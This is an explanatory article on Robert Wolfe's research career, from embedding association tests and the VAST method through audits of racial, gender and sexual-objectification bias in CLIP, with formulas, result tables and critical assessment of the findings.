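# Robert Wolfe: from bias audits of AI embeddings to the reliability of general-purpose AI

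## From English literature to tests of word embeddings, 2008 to 2021

Robert Wolfe is an information scientist and an assistant professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey. According to his Rutgers faculty page, *Robert Wolfe*, he works on making general-purpose AI models more reliable and transparent, partly by studying small open models as an alternative to proprietary ones.

Wolfe first studied literature. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in English at the University of Maryland (2008 to 2012) and a master's in English at Georgetown University (2012 to 2014). An older version of the CV covers the next seven years. He worked at DisputeSoft, a Maryland firm of experts in software disputes, as director of human resources, operations and marketing, and wrote memos supporting the firm's technical analysis. In 2019, while still in that job, he began a master's in computer science at the George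 Washington University in Washington, D.C.

His adviser at George Washington was Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist who measures social bias in AI. In 2021 he finished the degree and started a doctorate in information science at the University of Washington in Seattle. Caliskan also moved to the University of Washington, which lists her in its Information School. Wolfe's master's thesis and his first major conference paper both use a test that Caliskan published with two colleagues in 2017.

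### Embeddings and the association test

Software cannot calculate with words directly, so a language model uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or image, and related items have similar numbers. A word's numbers are based on the words that appear near it. GloVe, the method behind the 2017 test, starts by counting how often words appear within ten words of each other. The version Caliskan used had 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms, learned from 840 billion words of web text.

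Each list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to -1 (opposite directions). The lengths of the arrows drop out.

Psychologists had long used a different measure of association, reaction time. In the Implicit Association Test of 1998, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and most are quicker when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Researchers have since adapted it to sentences and images, and tests of this kind are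 called embedding association tests (EATs). Wolfe later applied the method to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space.

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, two groups of first names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

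A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In an invented case with two words in each group, the words in X score 0.10 and 0.06, and those in Y score 0.02 and -0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, so the numerator is 0.08. The four scores together have a sample standard deviation of about 0.052, which makes d about 1.55, a very large effect. Dividing all four scores by ten shrinks the gap between the group means to 0.008, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.55. A large d therefore means that the two groups hardly overlap, though their scores may be close together.

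A permutation test measures significance by reshuffling the words between the groups and counting how often chance produces a larger difference. Four words allow only six assignments, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six, which is why real tests use longer lists.

On GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.50 for flowers against insects, where the human study had found 1.35. European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did, with d = 1.41 (1.17 in people). For men's and women's names with career and family words, d was 1.81 (0.72 in people). These differences do not show that the embedding is more prejudiced than people, because the human d describes variation among test-takers and the machine d variation among words. In a draft from the year before, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain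 human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had already ruled out a direct numerical comparison and noted that d cannot exceed 2. Researchers disagree about how well such numbers predict harm in actual applications.

### VAST: checking embeddings against human ratings

GloVe has one embedding per word. Later language models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, compute a new embedding each time a word occurs and revise it layer by layer using the surrounding text. To run a WEAT on these contextualized embeddings with much confidence, researchers first needed to know in which layer, if any, an embedding still represented the word itself. Wolfe's thesis dealt with this problem. George Washington's record of *VAST* (2022) gives the full name as the Valence-Aware Semantics Test, but Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) changed "Aware" to "Assessing" in the conference version.

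Valence is a psychologist's word for how pleasant or unpleasant something is. It makes a convenient yardstick because people largely agree on it, and because psychologists have collected ratings for thousands of words. Wolfe and Caliskan used three such collections: 399 words that college students had rated, a standard list of 1,034, and one of 13,915 with ratings from online workers. They put each word into a sentence, ran the sentence through the model and took the word's embedding from every layer. For each embedding they computed a single-word form of the WEAT:

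d(w) = s(w, A, B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B together

Here A and B are the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the original test. A layer's VAST score is the correlation between these values and the human ratings, so a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Each word was tested in four kinds of sentence. The first was a random sentence from Reddit that contained the word, and the second was the nearly empty "This is WORD". In the third, the aligned setting, the sentence matched the word's rating, so a well-liked word followed "It is very pleasant to think of". In the fourth, the misaligned setting, the sentence clashed with the rating. If the scores differ across the four settings, the embedding reflects the context as well as the word.

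In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the random, empty and misaligned settings gave results within .01 of each other at layer 8. By layer 11 the empty sentence still gave .76, but the random one had fallen to .72 and the misaligned one to .55. At the top layer even the empty sentence gave only .32. This is probably because GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, and its upper layers lose information about the current word as they form the prediction.

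The top-layer embeddings still held meaning, but Wolfe and Caliskan found that 8 of the 768 numbers in an embedding made up more than 80 percent of its length. Those numbers largely determined cosine similarity, so all words looked nearly alike. When they subtracted the average embedding and removed the eight directions of greatest variation, the score for the empty sentence rose from .32 to .76. The removed directions also held useful information. Taken from one word, they were slightly better than the rest of the embedding at predicting whether the next word was a noun.

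At layer 8, with two directions removed, the scores reached .87 for the empty sentence and .90 for the aligned one. The .87 is the fairer figure because the human rating determines whether the aligned sentence contains "pleasant" or "unpleasant", and that word reveals part of the answer.

Two results from VAST are relevant to Wolfe's later work. After the same clean-up of the top layer, 8 of 10 standard WEATs showed stronger stereotypes than before, so an analyst who ran the tests on raw GPT-2 embeddings could have underestimated the bias. But Wolfe and Caliskan noted that some effect sizes, especially for names, changed with the number of directions removed, which the analyst chooses.

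The other result is that words stored as a single token scored higher than words split into several. Language models store common words whole and split rare ones. In GPT-2, whole words scored .70 at the first stage, while split words did not peak until layer 8, at .46. The experiment did not control for word frequency, so it does not show whether splitting or rarity lowered the scores.

Researchers still use pleasantness ratings this way. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a direction inside a language model that correlates at .71 with human valence ratings of 44,728 words. The matching direction for arousal, or excitement, correlates at only .23. *RPAM* (2026) tests a new association measure on the same students' ratings that VAST used. Changing the sentence template changed the correlation for one model, Mistral-Instruct, from .71 to .56, so sensitivity to the choice of sentence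 remains a weakness of the method.

### The study of first names

*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) appeared in November 2021 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, a few months before the conference version of VAST. Wolfe and Caliskan studied how language models handle names that appear rarely in their training data. They took 3,757 US first names from mortgage records in which people had stated their race, and used birth records from 1990 to label each name by gender. They gave each name the label of its largest group, which they acknowledged is crude for the 30 percent of names that both men and women bear.

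They then counted the names in reconstructions of the training text for BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. White men's names had the highest median count in every collection of text, and either Hispanic or Black women's names had the lowest. Rarer names were more likely to be split into several tokens. The correlation between a name's frequency and whether it had its own token was .835 in BERT, .792 in XLNet, .772 in GPT-2 and .630 in T5.

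| Names mostly borne by | Median count in Wikipedia | Single token in BERT | Single token in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% | 37.6% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% | 21.1% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% | 54.1% |

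BERT's figures rank the groups in the same order as the Wikipedia counts. Wolfe and Caliskan wrote that white men's names are the most often whole in every model, but their GPT-2 figure for Black women's names is slightly higher than the one for white men's names. Since Black women's names are also rare in GPT-2's training text, the figure may be a misprint.

In the main experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan held context fixed by collecting 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", a name about equally common among girls and boys born in 1990, and replacing it with each of the 3,757 names. For every name they computed self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its embeddings in different sentences. A high value means that the embedding changes little with context. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models and in every layer tested, with correlations between frequency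 and self-similarity from -.523 to -.763.

They also ran the single-word WEAT on each name. Among non-white names in BERT, the rarer ones lay closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of .492 between frequency and pleasantness. This correlation appears in the abstract, but it compares rare with common names inside the non-white groups, so it does not measure the gap between white and non-white names. It also depends on the word list. It is .492 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but -.021 with a shorter standard list of eight of each. In T5 the correlation was higher with the short list (.229) than with the long one (.020), and GPT-2 showed none with either. Among women's names in BERT, the more common ones lay closer to family words and further from career words (-.553).

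### The erratum

Rigidity could have two causes. The model may have overfit, memorizing the few training sentences that contained a rare name and representing every later use as if it were similar to them. Or it may have underfit, learning so little about the name that it leaves the initial embedding almost unchanged. To distinguish the two, Wolfe and Caliskan measured how far a name's embeddings moved from their initial representation as they passed through the model. For a rigid name, a large change suggests overfitting and a small one suggests underfitting.

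Their measure was linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, which compares two tables of numbers X and Y:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each table has one row for each of the 1,000 sentences and one column for each number in the embedding. CKA is high when two layers arrange the sentences in the same pattern. The paper reported that common names stayed closer to their initial representation than rare names did, with correlations between frequency and similarity of up to .702. It described the greater change in rare names as overfitting.

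On 29 November 2022, Wolfe (2022) reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that a bug in the code had swapped the tables' rows and columns before passing them to the CKA function. The code had therefore compared patterns among the numbers inside the embedding instead of among the sentences. After fixing the bug, Wolfe no longer found a significant correlation between frequency and similarity to the initial representation in any of the models.

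Most of the paper's results do not use CKA, so the counts, the token results, the self-similarity correlations and the WEAT correlations still stand, with the reservations above. The .702 figure does not, nor does a comparison that had found that names split into pieces moved further than whole names. Without those two results, the overfitting claim loses its main support, because self-similarity shows only that rare names are rigid, which could reflect either overfitting or underfitting. Part of the rigidity may come from the splitting, since the later pieces of a name always follow the same earlier pieces, whatever the sentence.

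Wolfe and Caliskan's abstract on the preprint server arXiv still gives the .702 figure and the old conclusion about overfitting, as does the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers. The VAST paper, which came out before the erratum, repeats the conclusion in its survey of earlier research, but none of its own results depend on it.

### Names in newer models

Later researchers studied names that are split into several tokens. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), by Haozhe An and Rachel Rudinger, examined both token length and demographic attributes as influences on first-name bias in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines unequal token support for names in large language models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse found no sign that token length affects which names a model picks,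 but they judged this from a graph and then left token length out of their statistical model.

Their experiment gave five small open-weight models, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families, a sentence with a blank, such as one about a 45th birthday, and made them choose between two first names to fill it. Across 300,000 answers, the models leaned toward women's names, older names, popular names and, more weakly, names common among white people. The preference for popular names appeared in all five models and is the closest result here to Wolfe's frequency effect, though popularity here means how common a name is among babies, not how often it appears in training text. The race effect was reversed in two of the five. The largest effect came from the order of the names, as the models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose whichever name came first. Bhetwal and colleagues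 shuffled the order, so this does not distort their averages, but an audit that didn't could easily mistake an effect of order for prejudice. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues more broadly that effects of the test itself can be as large as demographic bias.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used a different task, in which four small open models rated the pain of patients whose cases differed only in the name. Llama 3.2 gave all 16 names the same average rating, 7.33. In each of the other three models, the highest and lowest averages were at most 0.24 points apart, with no consistent order by race or sex. The results of the two studies may differ largely because a forced choice makes a model pick someone even when its preference is slight, whereas a rating lets it treat everyone alike.

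## Racial defaults in the image-and-text model CLIP, 2022

In 2022 Wolfe turned from language models to CLIP, which OpenAI had released the year before. Because CLIP places images and texts in one embedding space, he could measure the cosine similarity between a photograph of a face and a phrase such as "a photo of a person". He and Caliskan first studied CLIP's text embeddings, then ran three audits of how the model labels people. Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist at Harvard, joined one of the audits.

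### How CLIP assigns labels

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They found the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The captions served as labels, so nobody labeled the images specially.

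CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. It was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image had one right caption in its batch and 32,767 wrong ones. After each batch, training adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones. As a result, the embeddings of dog pictures ended up close to those of sentences about dogs.

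Zero-shot classification means sorting images by labels written in ordinary language, without training on examples of those labels. It reuses the same comparison. The user writes a sentence for each label, usually beginning "a photo of a", because one-word captions were rare in the training data. CLIP computes embeddings for the image i and for each sentence t, then turns the cosine similarities into probabilities:

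p(label k) = exp(c · cos(i, t_k)) / sum of exp(c · cos(i, t_j)) over all labels j

The scale c is learned in training and cannot exceed 100. CLIP always picks the label with the highest cosine similarity, but small differences in similarity can change the probabilities substantially. If c is 100 and two labels score 0.28 and 0.27, the first gets a probability of 73 percent. With this method CLIP labeled 76.2 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5 percent.

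With GPT-2, a researcher has to assume that cosine similarity between embeddings is related to what the model writes. CLIP uses this similarity to choose a label, so comparing two labels tests its output directly. An embedding association test (EAT) is less direct, because a large effect size (d) can come from differences too small to change any label.

The result also depends on which labels the user offers. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces with race and gender labels and added words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP ranked a crime-related or non-human label first for 35.0 percent of children aged 3 to 9. When they added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3 percent. OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) adds that the labels below the top one can also reveal bias.

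### CLIP's text embeddings compared with GPT-2's

CLIP's text network has nearly the same design as GPT-2, but OpenAI trained it to match captions to images instead of predicting the next word. In *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) compared the two models to see how the training goal affects text embeddings. They presented the results in Dublin in May 2022 at ACL, a large conference on language processing.

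They first computed the average cosine similarity between 10,000 random words in context. The average was .96 in GPT-2's top layer and .24 in CLIP's. The five largest numbers in an embedding made up more than 97 percent of its length in GPT-2, compared with 39 percent in CLIP.

They then compared both models with human ratings. Each score below is a correlation at the model's best layer.

| Test | What people rated | CLIP | GPT-2 |
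|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | Similarity of 65 pairs of nouns | .88 | .44 |
| WordSim-353 | Relatedness of 353 pairs of words | .72 | .44 |
| SimLex-999 | Similarity of 999 pairs of words | .48 | .25 |
| SimVerb-3500 | Similarity of 3,500 pairs of verbs | .30 | .21 |
| ValNorm | Pleasantness of words | .88 | .76 |
| STS Benchmark | Similarity of pairs of sentences | .73 | .45 |

CLIP beat GPT-2 on every test, though it had about half as many parameters (63 million against 124 million). But GPT-2's scores were sensitive to the set-up. Placing start-of-text and end-of-text markers around each word raised its RG65 score at layer 7 from .01 to .44. The comparison also omitted the embedding clean-up that had helped GPT-2 in VAST, but Wolfe and Caliskan wrote that CLIP beat even the cleaned-up GPT-2 in nearly every case. They could not tell whether the advantage came from the images or from the contrastive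 method, which trains a model to separate right pairs from wrong ones.

For the audits, the useful result was that cosine similarity works reasonably well on CLIP's text embeddings without any clean-up.

### "Person" as a label for white faces

Linguists call a word marked when it carries an extra element that its counterpart lacks, as "lioness" does compared with "lion." Sociologists have extended the idea to people, since speakers often name a group only when it differs from what they regard as normal. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP's labels follow this pattern. The paper appeared that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

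Wolfe and Caliskan used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection in which paid annotators had sorted faces into seven racial or ethnic groups, two genders and nine age ranges. They compared each photograph with the caption "a photo of a person" and with seven captions that named a race or ethnicity, such as "a photo of a Black person". If the plain caption had the highest cosine similarity to the photograph, they counted the face as unmarked by race. They did the same with gender and age.

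The plain label "person" ranked first for 47.9 percent of white faces. The abstract contrasts this with 5.0 percent or less for Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, and Latino or Hispanic faces. It omits the figure for Middle Eastern faces, just under 17 percent, which is still far below the white figure but makes the divide less sharp than the abstract suggests. For slightly more than half of white faces, a race label ranked above "person". That label may not have been "White", because the researchers did not check whether it was correct.

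Gender affected CLIP's labels less than race did. CLIP ranked "person" above both gender labels for 26.7 percent of men and 15.2 percent of women. When the alternatives were age labels, "person" ranked first for 57.9 percent of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7 percent of those over 70 and fewer than 1 percent of children under 10. This share fell at a younger age for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, it was 25.3 percent for women and 47.4 percent for men. In the one exception to the pattern, CLIP marked white men over 50 by gender more often than Black women of the same age.

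Some marking is ordinary description. Most people would call a baby a baby, so the result for small children is hardly evidence of prejudice. The study's other measure, self-similarity, which Wolfe had used for names, has the same problem and is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels. Images of white people were the least alike (.573) and images of Indian people the most (.626). Wolfe and Caliskan took this to mean that CLIP gives more weight to race when the person is not white. But the highest value for any age range was for children under three (.692), possibly just because babies look alike.

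*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) retested this default and found it less consistent. It compared "person" only with the label for the face's own group. In two collections of photographs, CLIP matched 51.15 and 54.12 percent of white faces to "person" rather than "White person", but in a third it did so for only 32.58 percent. It mostly matched Black and Asian faces to the label naming their race.

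Researchers have since looked for similar defaults in image generators. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 that the pictures Stable Diffusion produced for "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies markedness to software that rewrites a user's prompt before a picture is made, and measures how much more detail the software adds when the prompt names a culture than when it names none.

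### Morphed faces and hypodescent

Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the parent group with lower status. In the United States, where it is also called the one-drop rule, it helped expand slavery and enforce segregation. In 2011 Banaji and three other psychologists showed people faces that changed in small steps from Black or Asian to white. Viewers tended to place the intermediate faces in the minority group.

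Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, adapted this experiment for CLIP and presented it at the same FAccT conference. The three were also among the authors of *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (2022), which found a masculine default in embeddings of internet text. The morphing experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took photographs from the Chicago Face Database, which contains 597 US volunteers who stated their own race or ethnicity. They used only neutral expressions.
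2. They paired each Asian, Black or Latino face with randomly chosen white faces of the same gender.
3. They used an image generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, to represent both faces of a pair as lists of numbers. They divided the difference between the lists into 20 equal steps and generated an image at each point. This gave 21 images, with an even mix at the eleventh.
4. For each image, they recorded whether the minority label or "a photo of a White person" had the higher cosine similarity.

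They made 1,000 series for each of six combinations of group and gender, or 126,000 images in all. If CLIP had no bias toward either label, it should assign each one to about half of the images at the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of midpoint images to which CLIP assigned the minority label.

| Series | 75% minority face | Even mix | 25% minority face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-white women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
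| Latina-white women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black-white women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black-white men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian-white men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino-white men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

The effect for women is large. Even when the white face contributed three quarters of the mix, CLIP gave the minority label to slightly more than half of the Asian-white and Latina-white images. There is little effect for men. The Asian and Latino series leaned slightly toward "White", and the 53.8 percent for Black-white men is hard to distinguish from an even split. The 1,000 series reuse a much smaller number of faces, so they are not independent cases.

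In the human study, the effect was instead stronger for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggested two possible explanations but tested neither. Captions may describe women's looks more often, which could make CLIP more sensitive to racial features in women, and the training data may contain too few women of color. If CLIP had simply absorbed the human habit, its effect should also have been stronger for men, so the reversal counts against a close parallel between CLIP and people.

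The even mix is also even only in the generator's numbers, and it may not look halfway to a viewer. The researchers acknowledged that a generator trained mostly on white faces might lighten skin, though several experts looked through thousands of the images and judged them suitable. They also tested only the most popular version of CLIP, which accounted for more than 98 percent of CLIP downloads from a widely used software library, so the result may not apply to other versions.

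The choice of labels affected the results here too. When the researchers added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race" to the Black-white male series, "mixed race" had the highest average similarity for the intermediate images. People also recognize mixed identities more readily when those labels are among their options. But the similarity of "mixed race" was highest near the Black end of the series and fell toward the white end. If CLIP detected a mixture, the similarity should have peaked at the midpoint.

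### American identity in three models

Another of Banaji's findings inspired the third audit. In 2005 Thierry Devos and Banaji found that Americans implicitly associate being American with being white, even if they say all groups deserve equal treatment. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for the same association in CLIP and two newer models, SLIP and BLIP. They presented the study in August 2022 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. SLIP was trained on 15 million image-text pairs and BLIP on 129 million. BLIP can also write captions and answer questions about images.

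The first test was an EAT with eight ingroup words, such as "we", "our" and "familiar", and eight outgroup words, such as "they", "other" and "there". A positive d means that white faces were closer to the ingroup words than the other group's faces were.

| White faces compared with | CLIP | BLIP | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Black faces | -0.01 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
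| Latino faces | 0.45 | 0.65 | -0.49 |

The abstract describes white people as closer to the ingroup words than all three other groups. The table fully supports this only for the comparison with Asian faces. CLIP showed no difference between white and Black faces, and SLIP reversed the result for Latino faces.

Other tests used whole sentences. "A photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" lay much closer to Asian and Latino faces than to white ones in all three models, with effect sizes between 1.03 and 1.71. "Someone who is patriotic" lay closer to white faces in every comparison, though one of the nine differences was not significant. In CLIP and BLIP, "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" lay closer to the minority faces, which agrees with what Devos and Banaji found in people. In SLIP, it lay closer to white faces than to Asian or Black ones. The equal-treatment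 sentence is a doubtful test because the word "races" may by itself move it closer to faces that captions describe by race.

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the models' associations matched the makeup of real populations. They ranked 432 faces, 108 from each group, by similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" followed by a state's name. They then counted how many of the top 108 came from each group and compared the counts with 2019 census estimates for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. R², the share of variation that the counts and estimates have in common, was .74 for CLIP, .54 for BLIP and about .33 for SLIP. Models trained on more data had a better fit, but with only three models that also differ in other ways, this does not show that more data caused it.

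The embeddings therefore contain real demographic facts as well as stereotypes, and an association test alone cannot separate the two. But the rankings generally gave Black and Asian people a larger share than the census did. The researchers also found that the share of Black faces in a state's ranking correlated with white residents' scores on an implicit bias test at .64 in CLIP and .69 in BLIP, slightly higher than the .60 correlation for the state's actual Black population share. With 51 data points, differences this small may be due to chance.

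The measures described so far are of intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's embeddings. The study also measured downstream bias, which is bias in what an application does. When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7 percent of white people, 68.5 percent of Black people, 61.1 percent of Latino people and 2.8 percent of Asian people, although all of them were recruited for the database in the United States. When asked what state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53.2 percent of the Asian faces.

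The ingroup test showed the direction of the bias but was a poor guide to its size, and it would not have predicted these answers. In BLIP, it placed Latino faces further from the ingroup words than Asian faces, yet BLIP called Latino people American more than 20 times as often as it did Asian people.

In a final experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan gave a CLIP-guided image generator photographs of people with the prompt "an American person". The generator made Black people's foreheads 35 percent brighter on average. It also brightened white people's foreheads by 15.7 percent, so part of the change may be unrelated to race.

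### Missing words in captions

Captioning habits could explain much of this more simply. If people caption a picture of a white woman "a woman in a garden" and a picture of an Asian woman "an Asian woman in a garden", CLIP would have few examples that connect the word "White" with white faces. "A photo of a White person" would end up close to "a photo of a person", and its similarity to an image would hardly change from one face to another. In a morph series, the similarity of the minority label would fall while that of the White label stayed flat, and the best-matching label would switch where the two lines cross. If they crossed after the midpoint, the result would look like hypodescent, even though nothing in the model ranks one group above another.

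Wolfe and colleagues' measurements fit this account well. The similarity of the White label barely varied across a series, with a standard deviation of .007 to .010, compared with .013 to .028 for the minority labels. It also correlated with the similarity of "person" at .60 to .82, compared with only .11 to .40 for the minority labels. The researchers cited these results as evidence that white is CLIP's default race. The results are good evidence of such a default, but missing words would produce the same one.

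BLIP's captions also support this. When Wolfe and Caliskan had it describe the faces, it mentioned race for up to 36.7 percent of Asian people and up to 18.3 percent of Black people, but never for white people. BLIP learned from human captions, most of them from the web, so it probably omits white people's race because those captions do. In OpenAI's tests on ordinary photographs from FairFace, CLIP also gave the White label to only 58.3 percent of white faces, while it labeled 91.3 percent of the other faces correctly.

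A weak White label cannot explain the whole pattern, because CLIP chose that label slightly more than half of the time for Asian-white and Latino-white men. Something else must differ between men and women. Captions may mention race more often for women, but nobody has shown this for CLIP's training data.

The researchers' best evidence that the bias involves more than missing words comes from a test of pleasantness. They used the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the original WEAT and first checked the method on 900 photographs that people had rated, where its scores correlated with the ratings at .77. In the morph series, the more similar an image was to the Black label, the closer it was to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of .48 for men and .41 for women. This looks like a learned prejudice, because leaving out the word "White" would not by itself bring Black faces closer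 to unpleasant words.

But it does not explain hypodescent. For Asian faces the correlation was reversed (-.43 for men and -.22 for women), and for Latino faces it was close to zero. Among women, hypodescent was strongest in the Asian series, which had the most pleasant associations, and weakest in the Black series, which had the most unpleasant ones. If CLIP sorted mixed faces by a ranking from good to bad, the order should be the opposite. The default and the prejudice against Black faces are better treated as separate findings.

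Wolfe and colleagues concluded more broadly that CLIP "embeds the values of American racial hierarchy". They suggested that the Asian result may reflect the "model minority" stereotype, which praises Asian Americans while still treating them as outsiders. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim about racial hierarchy hard to test, because both pleasant and unpleasant associations would then support it.

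Even if the default comes from how people write captions, that does not make it harmless. Writers probably leave out "white" because they take it for granted, and they may do so because of a racial hierarchy. The dispute is whether CLIP learned a ranking of racial groups or only a habit of description shaped by one. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same images, one with ordinary captions and one with captions that mention whiteness as often as any other race. A simpler start would be to count how often the captions in CLIP's training data mention whiteness, but OpenAI has not released them.

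## Sexual objectification and the sources of bias in CLIP, 2023 to 2024

Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a set of body parts. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to women in sexualized pictures. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, with Yiwei Yang, Bill Howe and Caliskan of the University of Washington, looked for a similar bias in nine CLIP models. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth, OpenCLIP, was trained on the public dataset LAION-400M. The researchers presented the study at FAccT in June 2023.

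### Emotion and clothing

The photographs came from a psychology database of ten white women. Each woman posed fully clothed and partly clothed, showing anger, sadness and happiness both strongly and subtly. For each emotion at each strength, there were 20 fully clothed and 20 partly clothed photographs.

The researchers ran an EAT on each pair of sets. One attribute set had phrases such as "angry person", and the other had the same phrases without the emotion word. A positive d means the emotion phrases fit the clothed photographs better.

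For strong anger, d was significant in seven of the nine models, ranging from 0.70 to 1.37. For strong sadness, it was significant in five, ranging from 0.51 to 1.61. For happiness, it was significant and positive in only two. ViT-L14, one of OpenAI's models, showed no significant effect for anger or sadness and a reversed one for strong happiness (-1.08). RN50x4 showed no significant effect for any emotion. The paper's text reports six models with d above 0.80 for both strong and subtle anger, but its table shows five.

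Wolfe and colleagues suggested that CLIP may treat happiness as the default because people mostly post happy photographs online. They also suggested that "happy" may describe the viewer's pleasure rather than the woman's mood, but they tested neither idea.

The EAT result has two possible explanations. CLIP may fail to recognize anger in the partly clothed photographs, or it may associate the word "angry" more strongly with fully clothed women, whatever their expression. Testing the database's neutral faces could have separated these explanations, but the researchers reported no result for them. The average d across the nine models was 0.75 for subtle anger, not far below the 0.93 for strong anger, so clothing may account for much of the effect.

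Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect CLIP's result, covered only the face in the clothed photographs but both face and chest in the partly clothed ones. The researchers also used Antarctic Captions, a program built on CLIP ViT-B32, to write 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed. This difference appears in the output of an application, but unusual clothing gives a caption something else to mention, and that might happen with men too. The researchers could not check this because no equivalent set of photographs of men exists.

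### Professional women

For the next test, the researchers collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men from Google searches for scientists, doctors and chief executives, leaving out sexually suggestive pictures. The EAT compared six phrases describing someone as a sexual or romantic partner with six job titles. A positive d means that the women's photographs were more strongly associated with the partner phrases, relative to the job titles, than the men's were.

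The effect was significant in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The table gives d for strong expressions of emotion and for the three professions, with an asterisk for significant results.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Business | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 1.03* | 0.37 | 0.60* |
| ViT-B16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.76* | 0.79* | 0.11 |
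| ViT-L14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | -1.08* | 0.68* | 1.11* | -0.07 |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | -0.24 | 1.20* | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | -0.29 | 1.20* | 0.99* | 0.65* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29 | -0.06 | 0.05 | 1.13* | 0.88* | 0.48 |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.80* | 1.02* | 0.14 |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | -0.13 | 0.32 | 0.66* | -0.06 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.89* | 0.86* | 0.62* |

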